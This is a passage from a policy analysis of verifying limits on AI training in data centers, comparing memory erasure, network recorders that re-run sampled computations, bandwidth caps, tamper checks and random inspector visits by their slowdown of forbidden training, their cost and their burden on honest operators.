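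The assessment's figure of about 24 hours to erase a rack is extrapolated from this early test of a single disk. Amodo Design spent an hour and 35 minutes filling a one-terabyte disk and scaled the result up to a system with 15 terabytes. Writing to several disks at once might be faster. Amodo Design estimates that erasing one tray of servers, excluding the disks, would take 43 minutes.

If erasing memory takes 43 minutes, an operator that did it once a day would lose 3 percent of its computing time. Honest operators would lose this time too, which they wouldn't during a visit that lets lawful work continue. An evader would also lose any unfinished training stored on the machines, but the assessment doesn't estimate how much this would slow it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for erasing memory every few minutes, which is impossible if each erasure takes that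 long.

Devices on the network cables could record what enters and leaves each rack. Inspectors would later choose some records at random and re-run the declared program on the same input, using a separate machine. If the output differs, the rack may have been doing something else. The assessment's tentative conclusion is that this could slow training by a factor of more than 1,000 with little effect on lawful use.

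Checking a small sample may be enough. If inspectors re-run one computation in 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of finding a mismatch among 1,000 forbidden computations and a 95 percent chance among 3,000. The assessment suggests this might take about 1 percent of a site's computing power. The operator also has to make its computations exactly repeatable, which slows them by 5 percent, according to the AI developer Thinking Machines.

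Re-running outputs slows an evader because it might expose them, so it depends on detection as much as visits do. A speed limit on a cable, however, slows training even if nobody examines the traffic.

Re-running could also reveal an operator's models and customer data, especially if the other government controls the machine that does it. Cankaya proposes keeping the machine inside the operator's building and sending out only short codes that identify the records without revealing them. The operator could check everything that leaves.

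| Measure | Slowdown of forbidden training | Main burden on honest operators |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve two-day visits a year | 1.09 times | hosting inspectors on 24 days |
| Weekly three-day visits | 1.8 times | hosting inspectors on 156 days |
| 10-megabyte limit on data links | about 10 times | less capacity for video |
| Erasing memory | no reliable estimate | at least 43 minutes of lost work each time |
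| Re-running outputs | perhaps over 1,000 times | about 6 percent of computing, and some risk to secrets |

The rows for visits assume that the evader pauses and the honest operator doesn't. The table also omits an important drawback of the other rules, which make lawful training impractical at the same site. A company that wanted to train a small medical model would have to do it elsewhere, under different monitoring.

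The equipment might still be cheaper than frequent visits. Cankaya wants a monitoring system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At the chip price used earlier, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, so a system at 1 percent would cost $3.1 million. In the illustration above, twelve visits a year would cost the host and the inspectorate $3 million. A system at 10 percent would therefore cost about as much as ten years of visits.

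These are goals rather than measured prices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a network recorder that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is encouraging, but we can't infer much from it about the cost of equipping and guarding hundreds of data centers.

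### Checking for tampering

All this equipment would sit in buildings the operator controls. In Cankaya's design, monitors would continuously record who enters a data center and which devices they touch, and would watch the cabling and the perimeter. Inspectors would occasionally check randomly chosen cable splitters, sensors and seals. He expects physical security and random inspections to be the main defenses against replacing or altering the equipment.

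Random visits are better suited to finding tampered devices than to finding a training run in progress, because pausing the run doesn't repair a broken seal or restore a replaced device. Inspectors can also check a small sample. If an evader had altered 50 of a site's 1,000 devices, checking about 45 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only ten, inspectors would have to check about 200 for the same chance, but the evader would probably have fewer racks for training.

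These checks should also burden honest operators less. Inspectors looking at cables and seals don't need to see models or customer data, and they need expertise in networks and optics more than in frontier AI. Cankaya suggests designing the parts that inspectors may need to examine closely so that they can be replaced while the system is running. Inspectors could then take a part to a laboratory without stopping lawful work.

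International inspectorates already combine equipment with visits. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty member to another did.

Once such equipment works, the delay caused by random visits hardly matters. If the equipment made a run take 1,000 times as long, adding 12 two-day stops a year would make it take about 1,090 times as long. If an evader had disabled the equipment, the visits would matter because inspectors might discover the tampering even if the run was paused.

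The delay could matter more while governments are still developing the equipment to verify rules about computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify what data centers compute, but that a few years of serious work could make it possible. Among other options, they propose combining special monitoring hardware in data centers with a shared data center that both sides have checked. If developing this system took three years, an evader subject to 12 two-day stops a year would lose about three months of computing in the meantime. Governments might be able to use the simplest measure sooner, since *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that they could securely remove the fast links between racks with a year's preparation.
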